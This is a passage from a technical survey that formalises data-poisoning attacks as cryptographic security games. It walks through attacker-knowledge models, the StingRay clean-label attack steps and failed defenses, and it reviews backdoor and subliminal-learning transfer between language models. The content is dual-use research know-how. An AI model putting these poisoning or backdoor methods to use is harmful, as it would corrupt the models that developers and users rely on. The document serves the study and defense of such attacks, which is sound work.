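The adversary's advantage is the increase in its chance of winning compared with the same learner trained on clean data:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_A=\Pr[W(L(S';r))=1]-\Pr[W(L(S;r))=1]$$

The probabilities cover the draw of the sample, the learner's random choices and any random choices by the adversary. Unlike the formula in the encryption game, this one has no absolute value, because an attacker whose poison makes the rival app safer has no guess to reverse.

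Subtracting the clean result is especially important for backdoors. A trigger made of features that are common in harmless files may help malware evade even a clean detector. If 20 percent of malicious files with the trigger get past the clean detector and 90 percent get past the poisoned one, the poison accounts for only 70 percentage points. Researchers can measure this difference by training both models, but a company under attack can't because it has only $S'$.

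A defense can then come with a definite claim, for example that every adversary with a certain grade of information and a budget of 0.1 percent has an advantage of at most 0.05. A single adversary that does better refutes the claim. Security alone is not enough, because a detector that calls every file benign would be perfectly safe from anyone trying to get a harmless app blocked. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines two games, one to test security and one to test "completeness", which means that the system behaves as it should when nobody attacks it. Cryptographers likewise require that the receiver can decrypt a ciphertext, since a cipher that destroyed every message would also keep it secret.

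### A five-file example

A toy detector trains on five files resembling the rival app and gives the app the label that most of them have. Each file in the clean sample is malicious with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The attacker wants the detector to call the app malicious and may replace some of the files with malware that the antivirus engines label correctly.

With clean data, the attacker wins only if at least three of the five files happen to be malicious. The probability of this is

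$$\binom53(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+\binom54(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5=0.00856$$

Now suppose the attacker replaces two files without knowing any of their labels. The attacker wins if at least one of the other three is malicious, which has probability $1-0.9^3=0.271$. The advantage is $0.271-0.00856$, or about 0.262.

An attacker who sees the sample first can avoid replacing a file that is already malicious. With two replacements, this attacker wins if at least one of the original five files is malicious, which has probability $1-0.9^5=0.410$. The extra information raises the advantage to about 0.401.

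| Files replaced | Advantage without seeing the sample | Advantage after seeing the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.262 | 0.401 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

Each column shows the effect of a larger budget, and each row shows the effect of more information. Seeing the sample stops mattering at three files, because three malicious files always outvote the other two. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves a similar gap for a real learning method, where attackers who know the data's distribution but not the sample are weaker than those who see the sample.

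An attacker who can replace one file without seeing the sample has an advantage of at most 0.044 against the toy detector. A claim that the detector "resists poisoning" would mean very little without those details.

### What could serve as the key

The parts of this game correspond roughly to those of an encryption game:

| Encryption | Poisoning |
|---|---|
| Published cipher | Published learning algorithm and defense |
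| Secret key | Random choices in training, or private data, features or filter settings |
| Encryptions of chosen messages | Submission of chosen examples for training |
| Decryptions of chosen ciphertexts | Answers from the trained model before the next retraining |
| Advantage over guessing | Advantage over training on clean data |

The key is the hardest of these to match. Kerckhoffs wanted a small secret that users could change easily. Private training data is large and hard to change, since a company can't collect tens of millions of new files after a leak. It also isn't entirely secret, because the attacker supplied some of it. Barreno and colleagues (2006) found it unclear how much a defender gains from keeping the training set secret. Undisclosed features are more like the machine that Kerckhoffs expected the enemy to capture, because replacing them means redesigning the detector.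 An attacker may not need to know them, since simpler features can sometimes approximate specially selected ones (Huang and colleagues).

The learner's random choices look more promising. A training program can draw a new random seed for every run, and the seed can be as long as a cipher key. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret under Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. (They discuss randomness that a defense uses when the model receives an input, but the same logic applies to training.)

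However, the length of the seed is a poor measure of the protection it gives. Suppose there are $2^{128}$ seeds and a set of poisoned files works with 90 percent of them. The attacker then wins 90 percent of the time without having to guess the seed. Training with a different seed usually gives a model that behaves in much the same way, whereas decrypting with the wrong key gives nonsense. This similarity between models is also why surrogate models are useful to attackers. Huang and colleagues similarly noted that many random starting states may lead to the same decision function, and they knew of no strong security guarantees from this kind of randomness.

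Statistical tests can show whether new data differs from what the defender expects, but an attacker who knows the test can design data that passes it. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests* (Cheng et al., 2020) addresses this by first transforming the data using a secret key, so the attacker doesn't know what the test will measure. A company could change the key before every retraining, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's requirement that keys be easy to change. As with seeds, the key helps only if poison that passes the test under one key tends to fail under another.

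### Submitting examples and querying the model

Submitting a file for training resembles a chosen-plaintext attack in that the system has to allow it. Any user can upload to a public threat-intelligence platform, just as anyone can encrypt with a public key. So the designer of a detector that learns from such uploads should assume, at a minimum, that the attacker can choose some of them. The platform may also return a label for each file, from which the attacker can learn something about the labeling process.

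Attackers may learn more from the trained model. A deployed detector gives a verdict on any file a user scans, so an attacker can submit poison, wait for retraining, check how the verdict on the rival app or similar files has changed, and design the next batch accordingly. Barreno and colleagues treat the classifier in their 2010 game as an oracle that labels whatever the attacker sends it. Each verdict gives the attacker only one bit, but Bleichenbacher's attack on SSL also needed only one bit per query.

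To include this access, the game must repeat steps 3 to 5 for each retraining and let the adversary query the current model in between. Many analyses leave this out. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) distinguishes attackers who poison a fixed dataset all at once from those who adapt as the model changes, and notes that even the closest earlier work on proven defenses covered only the first kind.

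The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues works out how much repeated retraining can help in a simple case. An intrusion detector accepts any network event within a distance $R$ of the average of its training data. In each round it retrains on the events that it accepted. The attacker wants it to accept an event far outside this sphere, so in every round the attacker adds points at the edge of the sphere, on the side nearest that event. The average shifts toward them, and the new sphere accepts points that the old one would have rejected. To move the center by $d$ times the radius in $T$ rounds, the attacker needs at least

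$$M\ge\left(\frac{T-1}{T-d}\right)^{T-1}$$

points. For $d=3$, this is 27 points in four rounds but only 10 in ten rounds. A patient attacker therefore needs less poison, and a budget that doesn't mention the number of retrainings is incomplete.

These low figures depend on the generous assumptions that the attacker knows the sphere's position in every round and supplies all the training points. A real attacker might have to work out the position from queries. If $N$ legitimate points are present at the start, the minimum becomes $N(e^d-1)$ poisoned points. With 1,000 legitimate points, moving the center by three radii takes about 19,000 poisoned ones.

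### Why forging signatures is the closer match

Poisoning differs from encryption in how the attacker uses access. In an encryption game, the adversary's requests leave the key and the cipher unchanged, and the adversary uses the answers to learn a secret. An adversary who already knows the key can win with that knowledge alone. In poisoning, the attacker does the damage through the submissions themselves. An attacker who knows everything about the detector but cannot change any training data has an advantage of zero, while one who knows nothing about the toy detector's sample wins every time by replacing three files.

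A chosen-message attack on digital signatures is a closer analogy. The forger asks for signatures on some messages and wins by producing a valid signature on another. The poisoner gets the victim to accept some files and wins if this changes the verdict on another file, such as the rival app or a new piece of malware with the trigger. Both attacks are on integrity, and in both the attacker makes requests the victim is willing to grant and uses them to get a result the victim would refuse.

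An attacker can forge a simple RSA signature by combining signatures on harmless-looking messages, which is especially similar to clean-label poisoning. The poisoner gets correct labels for several files, and the learner combines them into a wrong classification of a file that nobody labeled.

Hashing the messages prevents the RSA forgery by ensuring that signatures on some messages don't help an attacker sign another. The designer of a learner has no similar option, because a detector can recognize new malware only if the label on one file influences its verdicts on others. This seems to be the deepest difference between the two fields, since the poisoner exploits the property that makes a learner useful.

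The encryption game fits well for some poisoners, those who want to learn a secret. In *Property Inference From Poisoning* (2021), several parties pool their data to train a model, and one of them wants to learn a property of the others' data as a whole. This attacker contributes poisoned examples, the challenger trains on the poisoned and clean data together, and the attacker then queries the model, choosing each input after seeing the earlier answers. The baseline is one half, as in the encryption game, and the attacker succeeds by guessing the property with a probability well above that.

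*Truth Serum* (2022) shows how much poisoning can help with this. A language model's training text contained a secret six-digit number. Without poisoning, an attacker who used the trained model to rank the possibilities needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find the number. When the attacker added 64 poisoned sentences to the text, the median fell to 230.

### Hardness and unavoidable damage

Encryption relies on the attacker's limited computing power, but defenses against poisoning usually cannot. The attacker is limited instead by budget and information, and one with enough of both can often calculate effective poison on ordinary hardware. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues imagined decision boundaries that would be computationally intractable to exploit even for an attacker who knew them completely, but they did not construct one.

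Computational hardness can help the attacker instead. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a backdoor that reverses a model's normal output when the last few numbers of an input form a message with a valid digital signature. Only the holder of the signing key can activate the backdoor, and nobody can feasibly discover it just by querying the model. However, the attacker has to build the signature check directly into the model.

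In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker could install something similar through poisoned labels alone. The attacker has a secret rule $V$ that determines which inputs are triggers, and poisons the data with $m$ examples labeled by $V$. If the resulting model responds to triggers and to almost nothing else, the training procedure has learned $V$ from $m$ examples. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender knows this procedure, and can run it on $m$ examples labeled by $V$ to get a working copy of the rule. So if $V$ is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to install this way.

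Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. When the secret turned the task into a problem cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance.

The result assumes that the defender already has enough examples correctly labeled as triggers or non-triggers, which makes it less reassuring than it sounds. Kaneko acknowledges that finding those examples may be the hardest part in practice. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training inputs, not just their labels, to the secret rule.

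A defender also cannot expect the attacker's advantage to be negligible. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that an attacker who controls 1 percent of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from guaranteeing an error rate below about 1 percent (recounted in Barreno et al., 2010). Collecting more data does not remove this limit if the attacker's share stays the same.

More data does make some predictions safer. If thousands of files resemble an app and nearly all are benign, a few malicious ones will not change a majority vote. But if an unusual app has only five close relatives in a training set of ten million files, an attacker can change the vote by replacing three of them. So it makes sense for the designer of a poisoning defense to promise a stated bound for a stated budget, perhaps with a different bound for each target, whereas a cipher's designer would promise an advantage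 close to zero.

### Games for evasion and for poisoning

Researchers have developed the cryptographic approach further for evasion attacks, which alter an input to a trained model. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) defines a game for attacks on image classifiers. The defender trains a model, and the attacker uses a specified set of oracles to produce an altered image. The attacker wins if the image gets past a detector and the model then misclassifies it.

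The oracles supply information about the model, the data, the training procedure or the defense. One oracle ranks above another if an attacker can efficiently work out the second one's answers from the first's. Knowing a model's parameters therefore ranks above seeing its scores for each class, which ranks above seeing only the chosen class. Many pairs cannot be ranked. For example, neither a model's architecture nor its scores can be derived from the other, so an attacker who has one is neither stronger nor weaker than an attacker who has the other. In poisoning, an attacker who has seen the training data likewise cannot be ranked against one who can query the model. The grades of poisoner are therefore only partially ordered, unlike those in cryptography, which run in a single sequence from weakest to strongest.

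Fenaux and Kerschbaum also correct for the errors a model makes without an attack, but they square the error rates with and without the attack before subtracting. One model trained to resist evasion got 37.4 percent of ordinary images wrong and 69.6 percent of altered ones. Its score is $0.696^2-0.374^2$, or about 0.34, while plain subtraction gives 0.32. The two methods can differ much more. An attack that raises the error rate from 0 to 30 percent scores 0.09, and one that raises it from 70 to 100 percent scores 0.51, although both add 30 percentage points. Plain subtraction seems better for poisoning because the result is the extra probability of harm.

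Several games for poisoning appeared in 2025 and 2026, each covering part of the problem. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), the attacker flips labels to change the prediction for one input, and a dataset's robustness is the smallest number of flips that lets the attacker win. The toy detector has a robustness of three if all five of its files are benign. The definition doesn't require knowledge of the victim's loss function. The attacker wins if any linear classifier that fits the altered labels makes the mistake the attacker wants, so an actual victim may withstand more flips. The measure describes one dataset and involves no probabilities.

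*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) is about systems that look up documents before answering a question, so the poison goes into the document collection rather than the training data. In its game, an arbiter gives the defender a set of retrieved documents, and the defender guesses whether the set is normal or corrupted. The attacker usually does the guessing in such games. An attack counts as stealthy if no efficient defender can gain more than a small advantage over random guessing. This tests whether a filter could detect the poison but not whether the poison does any harm.

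Villa and colleagues' security game is broader, covering attacks on both training and the finished system. A single condition defines what the system must do to stay confidential, correct and available. Separate flags specify whether the attacker can tamper with training data, tamper with inputs, or see the model's internals, which distinguishes poisoners who know the model from those who don't. But each flag is either on or off, so by itself it cannot distinguish an attacker who replaces one file from one who replaces three. In the five-file example, that difference raises the advantage from 0.044 to 0.991.

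## Attacker knowledge of features, algorithm and training data

The FAIL model of Suciu and colleagues has four dimensions that a tester can vary by degrees. Three concern the attacker's knowledge, and the fourth, leverage, concerns control.

| Dimension | Formal definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Features | $R=\{x_i : x_i \text{ is readable}\}$ | The features the attacker knows |
| Algorithm | $A'$ | The learning algorithm the attacker uses to design poison |
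| Instances | $S'$ | The labeled training examples the attacker has |
| Leverage | $W=\{x_i : x_i \text{ is writable}\}$ | The features the attacker can change |

Here $x_i$ is one feature of an example $x$. If the attacker is fully informed, $A'$ and $S'$ are the victim's own algorithm and clean training data, and $R$ contains every feature. Otherwise, the attacker trains a surrogate model by running $A'$ on $S'$ with only the features in $R$, and each gap in the attacker's knowledge makes the surrogate less reliable for predicting the poison's effect. An attacker with limited leverage may predict that effect perfectly but be unable to create the most effective poison.

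Suciu and colleagues give testers a list of questions about each dimension. On features, they ask which ones the defender could keep secret and whether the attacker can get their exact values. A company might compute some features with a private analysis tool, though an attacker may still change them indirectly. On the algorithm, they ask whether the attacker knows its general class, the training procedure and the trained parameters. On instances, they ask how much of the training set the attacker has, and whether it is enough to train a robust classifier. On leverage, they ask which features the attacker can change and what else changes as a result. For example, one of their test systems uses tweets to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. An attacker who posts tweets to change the words associated with a vulnerability also raises its tweet count.

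The same questions can show what a published evaluation leaves out, because a paper may state a limit on the attacker without testing it. Suciu and colleagues cite a 2017 neural-network poisoning attack that assumes the attacker knows every feature, but whose evaluation did not measure what happens when the attacker doesn't know them all.

### Perfect, limited and zero knowledge

That attack comes from Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. They use an older scheme, which Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, also set out. It writes the attacker's knowledge as

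$$\theta=(\mathcal D,\mathcal X,f,w)$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the training data, $\mathcal X$ the set of features, $f$ the learning algorithm and $w$ the trained parameters. A hat marks anything the attacker has to approximate, so $\hat{\mathcal D}$ is similar data that the attacker has collected. The main categories are:

| Category | Knowledge | What the attacker has to approximate |
|---|---|---|
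| Perfect knowledge | $(\mathcal D,\mathcal X,f,w)$ | Nothing |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | $(\hat{\mathcal D},\mathcal X,f,\hat w)$ | Data and parameters |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (Muñoz-González and colleagues) | $(\mathcal D,\mathcal X,\hat f,\hat w)$ | Algorithm and parameters |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (Biggio and Roli) | $(\hat{\mathcal D},\mathcal X,\hat f,\hat w)$ | Everything except the features |
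| Zero knowledge | $(\hat{\mathcal D},\hat{\mathcal X},\hat f,\hat w)$ | Everything |

Two papers from the same year, with two authors in common, thus use "surrogate learner" for different attackers. The attacker has the victim's training data in one paper and only similar data in the other.

Biggio and Roli think "zero knowledge" is an exaggeration. An attacker at least knows what task the classifier performs, and so roughly what data its builders used. The attacker also needs some idea of the features. For example, if a malware detector classifies programs by what they do when run, inserting code that never runs will not affect the verdict. For image classifiers, the attacker knows that the features are the pixels.

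The scheme is coarsest in its treatment of features. In every limited-knowledge category the attacker knows all of them. An attacker who knows only some must be placed in the zero-knowledge category, where the attacker's knowledge of everything else is also approximate. The commercial detector with a public architecture and some secret features doesn't fit this scheme either. In FAIL, a tester can give the attacker the right algorithm and 60 percent of the features. The older scheme covers leverage separately, as a constraint on how the attacker may alter examples.

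### How StingRay uses a surrogate

To measure the effect of each dimension, Suciu and colleagues designed a targeted clean-label attack called StingRay. In their malware experiments the attacker has written a malicious app $t$ and wants the detector to pass it as benign. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate by running $A'$ on $S'$.
2. From $S'$, the attacker picks a benign app that is already close to $t$.
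3. The attacker copies a few of $t$'s features into this app, using only features in $W$.
4. The attacker estimates how much harm the altered app would do on its own, and discards it if the harm is conspicuous.
5. The attacker adds the app to the poison, retrains the surrogate and checks its verdict on $t$. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the surrogate passes $t$ or the attacker reaches the poisoning budget.
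6. The attacker submits the poison only if the surrogate passes $t$ and its overall performance has hardly dropped.

Each altered app carries only about ten of $t$'s features, so it still looks like an ordinary benign app. Different apps carry different features, so from all of them together the detector learns to treat $t$'s features as signs of a benign app. For images, the attacker instead makes tiny changes to the pixels of a correctly labeled picture to move a neural network's internal representation of it closer to that of the target.

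The attack depends on the victim labeling the altered apps as benign. Suciu and colleagues tested this by building such apps and submitting them to VirusTotal, a threat-intelligence platform. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals still counted as benign, 10,536 (89 percent) also counted as benign.

Because the attacker tests the poison on a surrogate model, each experiment gives three success rates. Perceived success is the share of attempts that work on the surrogate. Actual success is the share that work on both the surrogate and the victim's model, which is what an attacker would achieve by submitting only poison that worked on the surrogate. Potential success is the share that would work on the victim's model if the attacker submitted everything, including poison that failed on the surrogate.

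### What each restriction did to the attack

The researchers tested StingRay in detail on two systems. The first was a small neural network trained on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 78 percent of test images correctly. The attack had 100 target images. The second system was a reimplementation of Drebin, a detector of Android malware with 545,333 features, each of which records whether an app has some property, such as permission to read the user's contacts. Drebin uses a linear support vector machine, which gives every feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features present. The attack on Drebin had 1,717 targets and could add up to 425 poisoned apps for each, about 0.5 percent of the training set. The researchers left out step 4 in these tests.

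The table gives actual success in percent. Where a restriction has several figures, they come from different settings.

| Restriction on the attacker | CIFAR-10 | Drebin |
|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 70 | 50 |
| Knows only some features | 63, 71 | 3, 12 |
| Doesn't know the algorithm or its settings | 65, 67 | 33, 35 |
| Has only part of the victim's training data | 68 | 27 |
| Has other data from the same distribution | 69, 62 | 21, 29 |
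| Can change only some features | 70, 71, 78 | 32 |

On CIFAR-10, no restriction made much difference. Keeping the network's architecture secret, for example, reduced success by only 3 to 5 percentage points. (In these tests the attacker used a network with one layer fewer, or with half as many neurons in some layers.)

Hiding features from the Drebin attacker made the largest difference. When the attacker knew 20 percent of the features, the poison worked on the surrogate model 79 percent of the time (perceived success) but on both the surrogate and the victim's model only 3 percent of the time (actual success). About 96 percent of the attacks that worked on the surrogate would have failed against the victim. With 60 percent of the features, perceived success was 77 percent and actual success 12 percent. The white-box attacker's perceived success was only 50 percent, so the less informed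 attackers were also more overconfident.

The reason hiding pixels had so little effect by comparison is uncertain. In those tests the attacker saw only the middle of each image, and Suciu and colleagues suggest that the outer regions are less specific to a particular image. Neighboring pixels also carry much of the same information, whereas a missing Drebin feature could be the one that identifies the target. Suciu and colleagues also seem to have misdescribed the two settings. They report that 39 and 66 percent of the pixels were unknown, but removing a border of six or three pixels from a 32-by-32 image leaves 39 or 66 percent of it visible. If those are the visible shares, the attacker who saw more of the image also had the higher success rate, 71 percent against 63.

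The attack's success depends on the other examples in the victim's training set. An attacker with a tenth of Drebin's own training apps succeeded 27 percent of the time. With the same number of apps from the same distribution but outside Drebin's training set, the attacker succeeded 21 percent of the time, and with about five times as many of these, 29 percent. A poisoned app works partly by reinforcing the benign app it came from, so it loses that part of its effect if the benign app isn't in the victim's training set.

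To limit leverage, the researchers let the Drebin attacker change only features from the app's manifest, a file that declares its permissions and components. These make up about 40 percent of the features. The attack's success rate was 32 percent with all the training data, 16 percent with a tenth of it, and 12 percent with a hundredth. An attacker limited to both a tenth of the data and manifest features did worse than one with either limit alone. This matters because most of the other tests varied a single dimension, and a real attacker is likely to face several limits at once.

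Leverage also mattered in two other systems. The white-box attack on the predictor of exploited vulnerabilities succeeded only 6 percent of the time, because tweets don't affect features that come from vulnerability databases. The same attack on a system that predicts which organizations will suffer a data breach succeeded 5 percent of the time with limited leverage and 63 percent with more.

For comparison, Suciu and colleagues put an existing evasion attack on a classifier of handwritten digits through similar tests. Its success fell from 80 percent with full knowledge to 3 and 7 percent when the attacker saw only part of each image, and to 10 and 20 percent when the attacker used a smaller network. An earlier study had found that the attacker's choice of architecture had little effect. Suciu and colleagues think the attacker's surrogate in that study was closer to the victim's model because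 of how the training set was built. So whether an attack transfers can depend on an experimental detail that a threat model with only two grades would not record.

### Three defenses that did poorly

The researchers also tested three defenses against the white-box version of StingRay. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) is the early filter that checks examples one at a time for harm to accuracy. A variant, tRONI, starts from a prediction the defender knows is wrong and looks for training examples that push the model toward it. Micromodels trains separate models on data from different periods and lets them vote on which examples are suspicious. It assumes that an attack is short and so affects only a few models.

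| System | Attacks undone by RONI | By tRONI | By Micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0% | 15% | None (it rejected all the training data) |
| Exploit predictor | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Breach predictor | Did not finish | 20% | 55% |

tRONI undid 40 percent of the attacks on the exploit predictor but reduced the predictor's performance to 67 percent of its clean level. Micromodels reduced it to 33 percent and undid none of the attacks. The Drebin figures cover only 97 successful attacks, because RONI timed out on the rest. None of the defenses was practical for the image classifier, where RONI would have had to train more than 50,000 neural networks for each threshold.

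These defenses look for individual examples that do noticeable harm. StingRay spreads the harm over many examples, so each one does too little to be caught when the filter tests it alone. Lowering the threshold catches more of the poison but also rejects more legitimate data, and the attacker can respond with examples that each do even less harm. RONI was also designed on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know the training set. StingRay could evade it even without that knowledge, by using a sample of similar data to estimate each example's impact.

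### Why less knowledge sometimes helped

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who could change only some of the pixels succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the white-box attacker, who could change all of them. Suciu and colleagues conclude that success may not rise steadily with an attacker's knowledge. This appears to contradict the ranking of attackers that cryptographers rely on.

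Some of the difference is probably chance. If the true success rate were 70 percent and the 100 targets were independent, about 95 percent of experiments would give a result between 61 and 79 percent. Every CIFAR-10 figure in the table is in that range. The white-box experiment also shows how much the outcome varies when the attacker's knowledge stays the same. Perceived success was 78 percent, actual success 70 percent and potential success 74 percent, so the attack worked only on the surrogate for 8 targets and only on the victim for 4. The two models had the same architecture and training data, and differed only because the software processed the examples in a varying order.

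There may be a real effect as well. Suciu and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change fewer pixels makes smaller changes overall, and the poison may then blend in better as a group. Even so, this wouldn't contradict the ranking, which concerns the best attack at each grade. Let $\mathrm{Adv}(B,K)$ be the advantage of an attack procedure $B$ that starts with knowledge and control $K$. If an attacker with $K_2$ can do everything that an attacker with $K_1$ can do, then

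$$\max_B \mathrm{Adv}(B,K_1)\;\le\;\max_B \mathrm{Adv}(B,K_2)$$

since the stronger attacker can ignore the extra access, as in cryptography. No such inequality holds for a fixed procedure. StingRay uses whatever it has, whether or not that helps. An attacker who may change every pixel could choose to leave some alone, but StingRay doesn't consider this.

A tester can correct for this by crediting each attacker with the best result that any weaker attacker achieved. Leaving chance aside, the white-box attacker's success rate on CIFAR-10 is then at least 78 percent. The correction works only if the weaker attacker has nothing that the stronger one lacks. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attacker had 80 percent of the victim's training images plus other images from the same distribution that the white-box attacker didn't have, so neither attacker ranks above the other.

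Biggio and Roli say perfect-knowledge tests give "empirical upper bounds" on the damage an attack can do. That is true only if the tester has found something close to the best attack. Otherwise the result is a lower bound, as in any other test, and a weaker attacker may do more damage than the test measured.

Researchers who study evasion treat such reversals as a warning sign. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists black-box attacks that beat white-box ones as a symptom of a defense that merely confuses the attacker's search. One defense it examines kept 80 percent accuracy against its designers' white-box attack, but only 67 percent against images altered to fool a different model. A better white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 30 percent.

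Demontis and colleagues observed the same reversal in some of their poisoning experiments, where poison designed on a surrogate did more damage than poison designed directly on the victim's model. They attribute this to the search procedure, which can get stuck on a poor solution and may find a better one on a smoother surrogate. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports a related result outside the study of attacks. It looks for the training examples that most influence a language model's behavior and then rewrites them. Examples chosen with a small model, OLMo2-1B, sometimes had more effect on a larger model than examples chosen with the larger model itself, and sometimes less.

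### How far the 2018 results carry

The detailed FAIL tests cover one attack on two classifiers. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a neural network for images, and the Drebin classifier is a linear model with binary features. The researchers also retrained the Drebin model from scratch on the poisoned data, but updated an already trained image network with batches that contained poison. They can't tell which of these differences made hiding features hurt the Drebin attack so much more. Their conclusion covers only linear classifiers. They call feature secrecy the most promising direction for these, but don't establish whether a defender should rely on it.

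The experiments are least informative about secret algorithms, because the attacker's substitute always closely resembled the victim's algorithm. The Drebin attacker used a linear model, and the CIFAR-10 attacker used a neural network like the victim's. The same poison can affect less similar algorithms very differently. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds one falsely labeled copy of a data row and checks whether the model's prediction for that row changes. The prediction flipped 98.7 percent of the time for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 52 percent for CatBoost, another tree-based method, and 1.8 percent for logistic regression, a linear method. This poison isn't clean-label, but the result suggests that an attacker who designs poison on a random forest could badly overestimate its effect on a linear detector. That would be consistent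 with StingRay, which needed an average of 77 poisoned apps when it succeeded against Drebin with full knowledge.

Recent attacks transfer well between neural-network image classifiers. *Osmosis Distillation* (2026) describes poison that makes a model learn a hidden second task. Poison designed on ResNet-18 succeeded 98.81 percent of the time when the victim used the same architecture and 97.90 percent when the victim used a different one, DenseNet-121. *FFCBA* (2025) reports that clean-label backdoors designed on ResNet-18 are also effective against another architecture, VGG19, when the attacker poisons 0.4 percent of the data. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), backdoors transfer even when the attacker also doesn't know the victim's optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters.

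The type of attack may partly explain these high rates. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the trigger and can pick one that many networks will learn easily. StingRay has to change how a model classifies an unmodified input, so it depends more on where each model's decision boundary lies. Cinà and colleagues also describe how an attacker unsure of the architecture can design poison against several surrogate models at once. Transfer is still not guaranteed. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that many attacks rely on knowledge of a specific model and lists transfer between models as a problem for future research.

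### Transfer between language models

For language models, an attacker may not need a surrogate. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using poison that makes a model mention a chosen entity when it performs particular tasks. With ten poisoned examples, 1 percent of the training set, the attack succeeded 38.8 percent of the time on average. In its most favorable configuration, it succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on 11 of the 12 models. Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which reports the largest pretraining poisoning experiments so far, also found that 250 poisoned documents had similar effects on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

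The evidence is more mixed for subliminal learning, in which one language model (the teacher) passes a trait to another (the student) through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers may start naming cats as its favorite animal. An attacker could use this to write poison that a filter would miss, if the effect carries over to the victim's model.

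When the training data consists of numbers, a teacher's traits mostly don't transfer to a student built on a different base model. Cloud and colleagues, who described subliminal learning in 2025, found that the teacher and student largely had to start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between the model families OLMo and Qwen and found no transfer in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether answers to ordinary instructions, instead of numbers, could pass on skill at counting letters. A student built on a different model from its teacher scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for a control whose teacher lacked the skill.

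However, a small effect may appear with enough data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers and the Llama student in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. The paper ran each setting only once, but smaller experiments with two runs showed the same gap.

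Ordinary language can carry a trait much further. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model, Gemma-3-12B, to favor a person or institution while writing short answers to general questions. They removed every answer that referred to the favorite, trained other models on the remaining 20,000 or so, and asked each model to name its favorites. The table shows how often each model named the teacher's favorite.

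| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Students trained on clean answers never named Reagan or Catholicism. The poisoned results don't follow any obvious measure of similarity between models. Gemma-4 belongs to the teacher's family but was the least affected by the Reagan data, while Qwen was the most affected by the Reagan data and the least affected by the Catholicism data. An attacker who tested only one combination of student model and dataset could easily misjudge another. The attacker in these experiments also supplied all the training examples, a much larger share than StingRay had.

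Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between writing styles and the things people write about, and that ordinary text can convey these associations while looking innocuous. They haven't identified which features of the text convey them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) separately varied the models' starting parameters, training text, the order of that text, model size and architecture. The teacher and student didn't need to share any of these for a trait to transfer, although transfer could be stronger in one direction than in the other. Knowing the victim's base model therefore seems to help an attacker a lot if the poison consists of numbers, but doesn't seem to be required if the poison is ordinary prose.

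## Attacker control over the training data

FAIL's leverage dimension covers only the features an attacker can change. It leaves out how many examples the attacker can change, whether the attacker can delete other people's examples, who labels the poison, which stage of training it enters, when it arrives, and whether the attacker can examine the model between retrainings. Testers can grade each of these separately.

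### Ranking attackers by what they control

As with knowledge, two attackers who differ in only one of these respects are usually easy to rank.

| Aspect of control | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Changes up to 100 examples | Changes up to 1,000 |
| Operation | Only adds, or only deletes | Does both, with the same budget for each |
| Labels | The victim labels the poison | The attacker labels it |
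| Stage | Reaches pretraining only | Reaches pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Timing | Acts only in the week before training | Acts at any time in the year before |
| Feedback | Never sees the model | Queries it between retrainings |

Whether an attacker can add, delete or replace training examples can matter as much as how many they can change. The definition of poisoning in the MIT lecture notes lets the attacker replace examples, while StingRay only adds them. The toy detector gives an app the majority label of five similar files. If all five are benign and a tie counts as benign, the attacker can win by replacing three files or adding six. Deleting files never works, because none of them are malicious. If one of the five is already malicious, the attacker needs two replacements, four additions or four deletions. Fewer replacements are needed because each one removes a benign vote and adds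 a malicious one. Whether a budget of three examples is enough therefore depends on the operation, and an attacker who can only add is neither stronger nor weaker in general than one who can only delete.

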